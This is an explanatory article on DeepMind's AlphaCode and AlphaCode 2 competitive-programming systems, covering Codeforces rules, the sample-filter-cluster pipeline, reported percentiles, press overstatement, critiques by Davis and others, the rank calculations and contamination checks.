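# AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 in competitive programming: how they worked, what DeepMind claimed and what critics said

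## Programming contests and what DeepMind claimed

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 are artificial intelligence systems that write programs to solve programming-contest problems. DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced AlphaCode in February 2022. It announced AlphaCode 2 in December 2023, after it had been renamed Google DeepMind. For each problem, each system generated up to a million candidate programs and automatically picked at most ten to submit. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode ranked near the middle of entrants in contests on the website Codeforces, and that AlphaCode 2 did better than about 85% of them.

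Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) described the first system in a February 2022 preprint, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. DeepMind (2022) announced it publicly in a blog post on 2 February, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*, and *Science* put the paper on its cover on 8 December. Google DeepMind's seven-page *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) followed on 6 December 2023, alongside the release of Gemini, the family of language models on which the second system runs. The figures in these documents reflect what the systems could do at the time. By September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported gold-medal-level performance by a Gemini model at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams.

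### How a Codeforces contest works

Programming contests began in the 1970s. Entrants receive the same written problems at the same time, write a program for each, and send their programs to a server, called the judge, which runs them automatically. A program passes if it prints the right output for every test input and stays within fixed time and memory limits. Codeforces, where DeepMind evaluated both systems, had more than 500,000 active users when Li and colleagues wrote the AlphaCode paper, and its weekly contests drew tens of thousands of entrants.

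Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, set out the default rules in a post on the site. A round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers may change either number. A problem statement usually opens with a short story, then gives the task, the exact input and output formats, and one or more example tests, each pairing an input with its correct output. Entrants can try their programs on the example tests before submitting. Hidden tests, which are more numerous and more demanding, determine whether a submission is correct.

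The judge tests programs in two stages. During the round, it runs each submission on a few hidden inputs called pretests, usually two to ten according to an introductory page on Codeforces, and the entrant learns either that the program passed or which pretest it failed first. After the round, the judge runs the surviving programs on the full set of tests, and a program that fails any of them scores no points. Before that final stage, an entrant who gives up the right to resubmit a problem may read other people's solutions to it and propose an input that breaks them, gaining 100 points if the attack works and losing 50 if it doesn't.

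Speed and accuracy both count. A problem that starts at X points loses X/250 points every minute, and each earlier submission for that problem deducts another 50. An entrant who solves a 1,000-point problem after 30 minutes, on the third attempt, scores 1,000 − (30 × 4) − (2 × 50) = 780. A correct solution always earns at least 30% of the starting value. Some rounds use a variant of the ICPC rules instead. In one of the site's "Educational" rounds, the penalty for each wrong submission was ten minutes (awoo, 2023).

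Codeforces also gives entrants a rating, which rises when they place better than it predicted and falls when they place worse. It resembles the Elo system in chess, in which a 400-point lead implies odds of about ten to one in favour of the stronger player. Ratings divide entrants into divisions, with Division 2 for the weaker group (the round that awoo announced counted only for entrants below 2100). A combined "Division 1+2" round has harder problems and includes the strongest entrants, so beating 85% of the field is a better result there than in Division 2.

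Problems have ratings too, from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest. Codeforces publishes these ratings only after the contest, along with tags such as "greedy" or "graphs" that hint at a method.

### The Backspace problem

Li and colleagues illustrated the format with a Codeforces problem called Backspace, rated 1500, or medium difficulty. The input is two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. A typist types *s* from left to right but may press backspace in place of any letter. Each press deletes the last letter of the text so far, or does nothing if the text is empty. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with *t*, and NO otherwise.

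Trying every possible set of backspaces would take far too long, because a string of *n* letters allows 2ⁿ sets, *s* can have 100,000 letters, and the time limit is two seconds.

AlphaCode's program works backwards, comparing the last letter of *s* with the last letter of *t*. If they match, it removes both and moves on. If they differ, the typist must have pressed backspace instead of typing the last letter of *s*, which also deleted the letter before it. The program therefore removes two letters from *s*, or one if only one is left, and leaves *t* unchanged. The loop ends when either string is empty, and the answer is YES if every letter of *t* has been matched.

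If *s* is "ababa" and *t* is "bb", the final letters, a and b, differ, so the program shortens "ababa" to "aba". The final letters differ twice more, so it shortens "aba" to "a" and then to nothing. Each letter of *t* remains unmatched, so the program prints NO.

The code is a bit untidy because it copies each matched letter into a list it never uses, as Shore's readable transcription in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming* shows. But it uses an idea that isn't in the problem statement, which is to work backwards and delete in pairs. Finding that kind of idea is most of the difficulty in a contest, and it separates these problems from a request such as sorting a list.

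Backspace also shows that passing the example tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. The problem statement gives four cases, and a program that only checked whether *s* ends in *t* would get all four right. It would fail a hidden test that includes *s* = "wlclsnht" and *t* = "ct". The answer there is YES, even though *s* does not end in "ct", because backspaces can remove "wl", "ls" and "nh" to leave "ct". More than a hundred longer tests follow that one.

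### Code-writing models before AlphaCode

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Repeating the prediction produces new text, or programs if the model was trained on source code. In 2021 the leading model for writing programs was OpenAI's Codex, which could complete short Python functions from a description of what they should do.

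The problems in HumanEval, the set OpenAI used to test Codex, are smaller than contest problems. The median HumanEval description has 396 characters and the median solution about 149, compared with 1,628 and 606 in DeepMind's own collection of contest problems. Unlike contest problems, HumanEval descriptions also tend to spell out what to implement.

The models of 2021 failed most contest problems. Li and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had reported solve rates of around 1 to 5%. On the hardest tier of APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, Codex solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt at each and 3.23% with a thousand. Even these rates were probably too high, because APPS had too few tests to catch wrong programs. Li and colleagues read one solution to each of 50 APPS problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved,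 and found that 60% of the solutions were wrong.

### What DeepMind claimed

AlphaCode's best-known result is an average rank in the top 54.3% over ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. This is slightly below the middle, since on average about 54% of participants did better than AlphaCode and about 46% did worse. AlphaCode's participation was simulated. The researchers ran the system on the problems after the contests and worked out where it would have placed.

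From the same ten contests, Li and colleagues estimated that AlphaCode had a Codeforces rating of 1238, within the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The top 54% figure is different because it compares AlphaCode only with the entrants in each contest. They suspected that stronger competitors enter more often, which would make the field in a typical contest stronger than the wider group of users.

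DeepMind also reported the share of problems AlphaCode solved. On a validation set of 117 Codeforces problems that appeared online after the system's training data, it solved 34.2%, with up to a million samples (complete candidate programs) and at most ten submissions per problem. Because the team had also used this set to tune the system, the result on a separate test set of 165 problems is more reliable. AlphaCode solved 29.6% of the test set with a hundred thousand samples per problem, compared with 31.8% of the validation set with the same number of samples. Li and colleagues attributed this gap to differences in the problems and to some overfitting, meaning that their choices suited the validation problems in particular.

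DeepMind's team knew of no earlier computer system that had been competitive with human participants in programming contests. In the blog post, DeepMind placed AlphaCode "at about the level of the median competitor" and conceded that it was "far from winning competitions". Yujia Li, the project's lead, wrote in a December 2022 email to the technology news site GeekWire that AlphaCode was solving around 30% of problems in ten submissions, while top programmers solve more than 90% in a single submission. Li added that the problems AlphaCode still couldn't solve were much harder than the ones it could.

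Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on the 77 problems from 12 recent contests, each with more than 8,000 participants, in Division 2 or the combined division. It reported that, within ten submissions, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems (about 33) and the original AlphaCode solved 25% (about 19). The 43% is not comparable with the earlier 34.2%, because the two percentages come from different problems.

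The team estimated that AlphaCode 2 ranked at the 85th percentile on average, compared with the 46th for its predecessor. That placed it between the "Expert" and "Candidate Master" rating bands on Codeforces. In its two best contests, it finished ahead of more than 99.5% of entrants. When a human coder specified extra properties that a correct program must have, the score rose above the 90th percentile. The team also listed drawbacks: the system needed a lot of trial and error, cost too much to run at scale, and relied heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad programs.

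### The "average human programmer"

Much of the press attributed a stronger claim to DeepMind than it had made. The technology site The Verge reported in a headline on 2 February 2022 that DeepMind had called its system "as good as an average human programmer". Slashdot (2022) reposted the item with the same headline and a summary that placed AlphaCode in the top 54 percent of "human coders". TechRadar went further in an article titled *DeepMind's new AI can write code that's better than yours*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, thought a headline like The Verge's inevitable but noted that DeepMind had made no such claim.

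Davis was right about that. Li and colleagues had written in their introduction that the comparison covered only people who had tried such contests, "a self-selected subset of all programmers", and they repeated the caution beside the results. DeepMind's blog post was less careful. It explained that the participation was simulated, but it left out the warning about self-selection and ended by crediting AlphaCode with a top-54% rank "in real-world programming competitions".

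The headline refers to programmers in general rather than contest entrants, and it isn't obvious whether this overstates or understates AlphaCode's ability. Most programmers never enter contests. Someone with years of professional experience but no contest practice might well solve fewer Codeforces problems in two hours than the median entrant. In that case AlphaCode would have beaten the average programmer at solving contest problems, but DeepMind did not test this.

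The headline also equates contest programming with programming in general, which makes the system look more capable than it was. A contest problem is fully specified, with a fixed input format and an answer that a machine can check, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Shore argued that the core of programming is working out what people want and expressing it clearly in a form that is easy to change later, and that algorithms and mathematics are a very small part of the job. The summary on Slashdot, unlike the headline, included the caveat that AlphaCode's skills were not necessarily representative of the tasks an average coder faces.

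Some outlets limited their comparisons to programming contests. GeekWire compared AlphaCode with the average human coder "in standardized programming contests". When AlphaCode 2 appeared, TechCrunch repeated Google DeepMind's claim that it did better than 85% of "competitors", but also said the system coded in Python, Java, C++ and Go. AlphaCode 2 wrote only C++ for the evaluation, because the team had found its C++ samples to be of higher quality.

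## From a problem statement to ten submitted programs

AlphaCode wrote its candidate programs independently of one another, ran them all and discarded nearly every one. Google DeepMind (2022) described this procedure as a replacement for the trial and error by which human competitors debug and test their code. Human competitors usually repair a program that fails, but AlphaCode never revised its programs, so when one failed, it could solve the problem only if another sample was already correct.

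### Training

AlphaCode writes programs with a transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models. Its encoder processes the problem statement, and its decoder writes the program one token (a short piece of text or code) at a time. Li and colleagues built five sizes of the model, from about 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

DeepMind first pre-trained the models on 715 GB of public code in twelve languages from GitHub. The team cut each file at a random point, gave the encoder the text before the cut and trained the decoder to predict what came after it. They also trained the encoder to fill in masked tokens. After pre-training alone, the models could solve very few contest problems, but pre-training made the next stage far more effective. With 100,000 samples per problem, a one-billion-parameter (1B) model solved 21.5% of validation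 problems with pre-training and 10.5% without it.

The next stage, fine-tuning, used 13,328 contest problems with hundreds of human submissions each. Many submissions were wrong; in C++, only 27% were correct. The team kept the wrong ones and added a label above each problem statement, with the problem's difficulty rating, its tags, the programming language and whether the submission was correct. When AlphaCode later attempted a new problem, the label always specified a correct solution.

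Ordinary training raises the probability of every human solution in the data, which suits contests poorly because a problem may have many valid solutions and an entrant needs only one. Li and colleagues therefore used GOLD, a method that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability. The model can then improve at approaches it can already partly produce and learn little from the others. If *P* is the model's probability for the next token in a human solution, ordinary training follows the gradient of log *P*, and GOLD multiplies that gradient by *P*. AlphaCode's version multiplied it by the square root of *P*, with a minimum weight of 0.05 to keep training stable. A token with probability 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1.

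Imitating every solution is the wrong target, as one training run showed. After about 50,000 steps, a 1-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting human solutions to the validation problems, which is normally a sign to stop training, but the share of problems it solved kept rising well past that point.

### Sampling with random hints

AlphaCode wrote half its samples in Python and half in C++. The real tags and difficulty ratings were not yet published at contest time, so the system assigned each sample a random rating between 800 and 3500 and random tags from the 50 most popular.

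The tags changed which algorithms the model wrote. In the problem Gregor and Cryptography, the program receives a prime number *P* and must find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide *P*. A program could search for a pair, but 2 and *P* − 1 always work, because both leave a remainder of 1. Over 2,048 samples, the model produced 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with the tag "brute force".

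Choosing new random tags for every sample worked about as well as using the problem's true tags. A 1B-parameter model that drew 1,024 samples per problem solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for each sample and 13.3% with the true tags. It solved 11.9% when all the samples for a problem shared one random set.

### From a million samples to ten

AlphaCode next ran every sample on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that gave a wrong output. For the 41B model, an average of 0.73% of samples passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. The number varied widely between problems, and on about 8% of validation problems none of the million samples passed.

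Many of the 7,300 remaining programs did the same thing with different code, so AlphaCode grouped them by behaviour to avoid wasting its ten submissions on duplicates. The team had trained a second model to write new test inputs from a problem statement. The system ran up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 of these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. It didn't need the correct outputs, because the inputs served only to tell programs apart. In the Backspace problem, an input such as "wlclsnht" and "ct" would separate a correct program from one that only checks whether *s* ends in *t*.

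AlphaCode submitted one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, and suggested that correct programs all behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Suppose 200 of the 7,300 survivors are correct. Ten random picks would include a correct one about 24% of the time. If the 200 form one of the ten largest clusters, AlphaCode is sure to submit one of them.

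### What AlphaCode 2 changed

AlphaCode 2 kept this sequence but replaced the models. Google DeepMind started from Gemini Pro and fine-tuned it with GOLD on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs. The team varied the training settings to produce a family of models, then fine-tuned them again for fewer steps on higher-quality data. The system divided its samples evenly among the models so that they would try different approaches.

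The other new part was a scoring model, also fine-tuned from Gemini Pro, which estimated the probability that a program was correct. AlphaCode 2 submitted the highest-scoring program from each of the ten largest clusters, whereas AlphaCode had chosen at random within a cluster.

| | AlphaCode (41B model) | AlphaCode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages sampled | Python and C++ | C++ only |
| Samples per problem | up to 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
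| Average share passing the example tests | 0.73% | about 5% |
| Average number left from a million | about 7,300 | about 50,000 |
| Choice within a cluster | random | highest score |
| Submissions per problem | at most 10 | at most 10 |

The two pass rates come from different problems, so the table shows only roughly how much better the newer samples were. Google DeepMind did not report how much each change contributed to the final result.

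### Why the systems needed so many samples

Li and colleagues measured success with 10@*k*, the share of problems a system solves when it draws *k* samples and submits at most ten of them, and pass@*k*, the share it solves when it may submit all *k*. No method of choosing the ten submissions can raise 10@*k* above pass@*k*, because it can only choose from the *k* samples.

If each sample is correct with probability *p*, all *k* samples fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one sample in 100,000 is correct on a given problem, a thousand samples include a correct one about 1% of the time, ten thousand about 10%, a hundred thousand about 63%, and a million almost always.

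The table below gives 10@*k* on the 117 validation problems. The first seven rows show a 1B model as the team added one technique at a time, and the last two show the 41B model.

| | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| + masked tokens in the encoder | 6.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| + tempering | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
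| + tags and ratings | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + correct/incorrect labels | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| 41B without clustering | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41B with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

(Tempering is an adjustment to the model's probabilities during training that reduces overfitting.)

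Without clustering, the 41B model solved about 20 problems with a thousand samples per problem. The next three tenfold increases in samples added roughly eight, five and four problems. The correctness labels and GOLD helped most when there were few samples. Clustering helped the 1B model only at large sample counts. With clustering, both models did about as well on 100,000 samples as they did on a million without it.

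These scores are inflated because the dataset's tests accept some programs that are wrong or too slow. Li and colleagues checked 50 of a 1B-parameter model's passing solutions by hand, as they did for APPS, and found that 4% were wrong and another 42% were too slow.

The growth is slow even though the formula predicts that the chance of failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced this to differences between problems. On 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that each problem individually follows the formula, but the average improves slowly because a few problems have extremely small values of *p*. They proved that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as *k*^(−*b*),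 a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, only such a distribution gives this result.

Suppose a set has ten problems with *p* = 1/1,000, ten with 1/10,000, ten with 1/100,000 and ten with 1/1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in samples then solves roughly ten more problems. AlphaCode's curves look close to this. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found the same near-straight lines with other models on DeepMind's contest problems. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspected had seen less code in training, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

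### The gap between writing a correct program and choosing it

Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the ten submissions. When they chose at random without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples the model drew. Filtering made extra samples useful, and clustering made them more useful. Even so, the solve rates with both methods stayed well below pass@*k*, so on some problems AlphaCode wrote a correct program but didn't submit it.

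Contest problems are a favourable case because every statement comes with tests. Brown and colleagues studied sampling on mathematics problems that had no tests. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Majority voting and learned scoring models, which had to pick one answer, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports a similar gap for a smaller model. Its samples included a correct answer 88% of the time, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45%.

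Better test inputs are one way to narrow the gap. AlphaCode gained nothing from more than 50 generated inputs, possibly because its input-writing model had learned to imitate tests in general, not to distinguish between candidate programs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that learns to write inputs that distinguish between candidates. The model's results kept improving with more inputs after simpler methods had levelled off, and its advantage was largest on hard problems.

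### Would longer programs need impossibly many samples?

Davis saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in this approach, though he said DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well. He thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with program length. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with programs of about 20 lines, so a 200-line program, the length of a standard second-year assignment, might need 10⁶⁰. Davis added that nobody could be sure without an experiment.

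The figure follows if every line has the same chance of being correct, regardless of the lines before it. If the chance of getting 20 lines right is one in a million, the chance for each line is about one in two, so 200 lines would all be correct once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a similar thought from a colleague in an update to his otherwise admiring post, *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. He compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction. Each operation in such a machine may spoil the result, so the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of operations, and the operator has to repeat the computation exponentially many times to recover it. This limits the size of the programs the machine can run.

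Davis's starting figure of a million samples for a 20-line program is unreliable, because the number needed varies widely between problems. The 41B model solved a sixth of the problems with a thousand samples and failed on two thirds of them with a million. Lines of code also differ in difficulty. In Backspace, the hard part is deciding to work backwards, and much of the rest is routine. A long program with one hard idea and 180 routine lines could be much easier to sample than Davis's calculation implies.

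Researchers still disagree about whether success falls exponentially with length, and the best recent evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, not contest programs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that an exponential curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that averages over many tasks can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant.

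Another reply, supported by DeepMind's own results, is that better models need far fewer samples to reach a given score. Li and colleagues found that larger models scored higher with few samples and gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. Brown and colleagues later found that models from one family have S-shaped curves of score against number of samples, with the same slope but shifted sideways. The two findings are compatible if the smaller AlphaCode models were still on the flat early part of the curve.

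AlphaCode 2 matched AlphaCode's million-sample score with about 100 samples. The gain came mainly from better samples, because clustering and scoring can have made little difference with so few. If about 5% of samples pass the example tests, only about five of the hundred remain, and the system can submit them all.

This is a better reply to Davis's number than to his argument. If a 20-line program now takes 100 samples, then by his arithmetic the chance of getting each line right is about 0.8, and a 200-line program would still take 10²⁰ samples. If the chance were 0.99, the 200-line program would take about eight. On these assumptions, a modest improvement in reliability per line enormously reduces the number of samples needed, but AlphaCode 2 had not improved enough to make long programs practical.

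A programmer would write a 200-line program in parts and test each one. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained models to split a problem into functions and write several versions of each. Six functions with eight versions each take 49 runs of the model, one for the plan and 48 for the functions, and can combine into 8⁶ = 262,144 programs. With 500,000 tokens per problem, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 48% of problems on a contest benchmark, compared with 46% for the best rival training methods. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 18%, compared with 29% for the best rival. The method still tests only complete programs, so it moves much of the computation from writing candidates to running them. The exponential growth Davis described would go away only if the system could check each function separately.

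### Dependence on the example tests

Davis also objected that AlphaCode would be "completely at a loss" without example tests. He thought that human entrants could usually manage with a little more work, but that AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. He did not measure this, and the figure probably reflects the 99% of samples that filtering removes.

The actual loss without filtering would depend on the problem. Ten random submissions succeed 65% of the time if one sample in ten is correct, but only 0.01% of the time if one in 100,000 is. AlphaCode would still have solved some of the easiest problems, but it would have lost nearly all the benefit of large-scale sampling, as the flat curve for random choice shows. Clustering might have recovered part of the loss, since it doesn't use the expected outputs, but the largest clusters among a million unfiltered programs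 could easily consist of incorrect ones.

AlphaCode used the examples in the problem statement mainly to filter its samples, and they mattered much less as text for the model to read. When Li and colleagues deleted them from the statement given to a 1B-parameter model, its solve rate with 1,024 samples fell from 13.75% to 10.42%. Deleting the specification of inputs and outputs cut it to 4.81%. AlphaCode 2 also used the examples as a filter, discarding about 95% of its samples. Later systems dropped this kind of hand-designed selection.

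Davis also noticed later that every problem he had looked at used the same input layout, with the number of test cases on the first line. He suspected that a different layout might break the system. DeepMind did not test one in its experiments with altered problem statements.

### Was the search blind?

Li and colleagues tested whether AlphaCode tries every program vaguely related to the topic until one fits, as the monkey comparison suggests. They used a simplified version of the Codeforces problem Cherry, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. They reworded the statement in several ways, drew 50,000 samples from a 1B-parameter model and counted how many solved the problem as first worded.

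With the original description, for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers, 17.1% of the programs were correct. The share fell to 3.2% when the description was changed to the largest product of any two numbers, and to 0.1% when it was changed to the smallest product of neighbours. It was 19.4% with a longer version that included an irrelevant story about a birthday present. The model was clearly responding to the description, because a search that ignored it would have found about as many correct programs with every version.

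How precisely it responded is less clear. When the team swapped variable names at random in another test, making the statements inconsistent, a 1B model still solved 10.1% of problems, down from 13.5%. Cherry was also an easy case, because the simplified version reveals the idea needed to solve the original. Another problem, Mocha and Math, describes a complicated series of operations on a list, and the solver has to notice that the answer is the bitwise AND of all its elements (a 1 in each binary place where every number has a 1). When the team revealed this by rewriting the statement to ask for the AND directly, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to 55%.

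## How the contest ranks were calculated and whether the problems were new

DeepMind simulated contest participation for both AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 by submitting the selected programs to the Codeforces judge after the contests had finished. The judge's verdicts were real, but the researchers had to assume when each program would have been submitted, and a contest score depends heavily on submission time.

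### AlphaCode's simulated contests

Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants, so they could not pick favourable ones. The system drew samples from the 41B model and a 9B one. The team assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would generate samples throughout each contest.

Clustering needs many samples, so AlphaCode could not submit programs as soon as it found them. It sent up to ten per problem in three batches: one program, then five, then the rest. The batches went out after 10%, 50% and 90% of the contest, or earlier if about 41, 410 and 8,192 samples had passed the example tests. The team treated every contest as two hours long and allowed two minutes for clustering, so the batches went out no later than minutes 14, 62 and 110. On some easy problems, the first program went out in minute 2.

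AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average. That figure would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the largest possible one. "About the median" describes AlphaCode running on 7,500 chips, because with fewer it would have submitted later and ranked worse.

The 54.3% is an average of three runs, which gave 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. The second and third runs reused the first run's samples in a different order, with new inputs for clustering and new random choices within clusters. The 9.5-point gap between the highest and lowest results therefore came only from ordering and selection. New samples or a retrained model could have added more variation, but the team didn't have the computing power to test this.

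The team estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1238 by calculating how it would have changed had AlphaCode entered the ten contests in order. They used their own copy of the Codeforces formula, which reproduced other participants' ratings to within 15 points.

### How much depended on one easy problem

In the first run, AlphaCode solved 15 problems across the ten contests, and 11 of those problems were rated 1000 or lower. Many human entrants also solve only the easiest problem or two, so speed and wrong submissions decide the order among them. The table shows results from three contests.

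| Contest | Solved within ten submissions | Wrong submissions first | Minute | Share of entrants who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1623, all runs | A (800) and B (1100) | 0 and 0 | 14 and 14 | 20.9% |
| 1608, all runs | A (800) | 0 | 2 | 46.3% |
| 1615, second run | A (800) | 0 | 2 | 47.2% |
| 1615, first run | A (800) | 4 | 10 | 91.2% |

In contest 1608, AlphaCode solved one problem of the lowest difficulty and, with the minimum time penalty, still ranked ahead of more than half the field. With the maximum penalty, the same program would have ranked it behind 95.7% of entrants. Under the default scoring rules, a solution submitted in minute 2 earns 99% of a problem's points, and one submitted in minute 120 earns 52%.

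In contest 1615, the first and second runs solved the same single problem, but their ranks differed by 44 percentage points. The four wrong submissions account for nearly all of the difference, because removing the time penalty leaves the first run at 91.2%.

Li and colleagues mentioned that AlphaCode had solved a problem rated 1800, but it did so only in the third of three runs, after 91 wrong submissions. The team had set its own limit of ten submissions per problem to keep the comparison with people fair. The hardest problem AlphaCode solved within that limit was rated 1700, and it solved it in all three runs with at most one wrong submission. Without the limit, its average rank improved to 48.8%, but it needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4.

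AlphaCode also had an advantage that live entrants could not have had. Some problems accept several correct outputs. One, for example, asks for any *n* different regular bracket sequences, so a correct program may print a different list from the one in the statement. AlphaCode's filter compared outputs with a single expected answer and would have discarded such a program. For these problems, the team replaced the example output with the one that most human solutions produced, which they could know only after the contest. The change affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run. Li and colleagues called the advantage slight, but AlphaCode solved so few problems per contest that the change could have noticeably affected its average rank.

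Even a perfectly simulated rank would show only how AlphaCode compares with people under a two-hour limit. Many entrants could solve more of the problems if they had a week, but AlphaCode would gain much less from the extra time because each further improvement took about ten times as many samples.

### How AlphaCode 2's percentile was worked out

Google DeepMind ranked AlphaCode 2 differently. For each of its 12 contests, the team divided every human score by the best human score, so the winner had 1. They averaged these normalised scores across contests at each rank to get a curve of typical score against percentile, then found where AlphaCode 2's average normalised score fell on it. That point is at about 87% on the published graph, but the text gives it as the 85th percentile. The calculation includes a simulated time penalty, which assumes that the system works from the easiest problem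 to the hardest and finishes sampling for the last one at the two-hour mark.

Averaging scores instead of ranks favours an erratic entrant. Suppose the typical score is 0.1 at the 50th percentile, 0.2 at the 80th and 0.6 at the 99th. A system at the 50th percentile in one contest and the 99th in another has an average percentile of 74.5, but its average score of 0.35 puts it above the 80th percentile. If the curve gets steeper towards the top, the percentile read from the average score is always at least as high as the average percentile. AlphaCode 2 placed near the very top in two contests and far lower in others, so the method probably helped it, but Google DeepMind didn't publish the contest-by-contest ranks that would show by how much.

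### A reconstruction from public submissions

Horace He, a programmer who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, filled in much of the missing detail in December 2023. He found the accounts that Google DeepMind had used, most of them named after animals, and saw that they had submitted repeatedly to the same 12 contests, mainly between mid-October and November. He picked one full run, noted which problems it solved and after how many wrong submissions, added the time penalty, and looked up the rating of human entrants with similar scores. In contest 1837, for instance, three solved problems and a penalty of 118 corresponded to a rating of 1104.

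Across 11 of the contests, the average was 1630, which he rounded to about 1650 in his summary. The run solved 43% of the problems, the same share Google DeepMind had reported. He also checked whether he had picked a run by a weaker model. Other runs solved only two of the problems that this one failed, and those runs failed other problems.

Google DeepMind had placed the system "just between" Expert and Candidate Master. Expert covers ratings from 1600 to 1899 and Candidate Master starts at 1900, so the phrase suggests a rating near 1900, while He's estimate is near the bottom of Expert. Under the Elo formula, an entrant rated 1900 should beat one rated 1640 about four times in five. The difference in averaging may explain part of the gap. A reader of the post argued for using the median instead of the mean, and calculated that someone rated 1778 would beat the system half the time, which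 is closer to Google DeepMind's description but still below it.

He's estimate, which put a rating of 1650 at around the 85th to 90th percentile of Codeforces users, fits the claimed percentile better. But AlphaCode's own results showed that users are an easier comparison group than contest entrants.

Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. Eleven of the 12 came from Division 2, and only one from the harder combined division. The most recent was from June, months before the tests, and the set included contests 1841 and 1845 but skipped 1844. Codeforces declared one of the 12, contest 1814, unrated halfway through, which probably led many people to stop competing and made their final scores easier to beat. These problems make the 85% weaker evidence than AlphaCode's 54.3%, for which the team used every large contest in a month, but they don't show that Google DeepMind picked contests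 to suit the system.

Speed on easy problems raised the rating considerably. In Codeforces Round 880, AlphaCode 2 performed at a level of 2196, although entrants rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems more slowly. He thought it fair to count a machine's speed, but also calculated ratings as if it had submitted everything at once. A rank earned through speed is weak evidence of how hard a problem the system can solve. Apart from one problem rated 3200, the only problems it solved above 1600 were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700.

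### Whether AlphaCode had seen its problems before

Many entrants post their solutions online after a contest, and Codeforces publishes explanations of how to solve the problems. A model trained on those pages could repeat an answer without working it out. To guard against this, Li and colleagues split their data by date. All of AlphaCode's training data was public by 14 July 2021, the validation problems appeared between 15 July and 20 September, and the test problems appeared after that. Google DeepMind described the ten December contests as "each newer than our training data".

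DeepMind also tested whether splitting the problems by date worked, by taking one solution from each training problem and running it on the validation problems. These copied solutions solved 4.1% of the validation set when DeepMind split the problems at random, but none when it split them by date. A 1B-parameter model trained only on GitHub code solved 0.8% under the random split and 0% under the split by date.

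AlphaCode could still have copied important pieces of old programs. To check, the team took 100 of AlphaCode's correct programs for 16 validation problems and found the longest stretch of text each one shared with the training data. They did the same for human solutions. The average stretch was slightly longer for AlphaCode, but fewer than 1% of its programs shared more than 600 characters with the contest training data, compared with about 3% of human ones. Most of the shared text was code for reading input. The team also broke 50 programs into fragments found in the training data and saw no copied core logic.

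This is good evidence against verbatim copying. It does not rule out the reuse of a known algorithm with new variable names, but human entrants often reuse known algorithms too, and the rules allow it.

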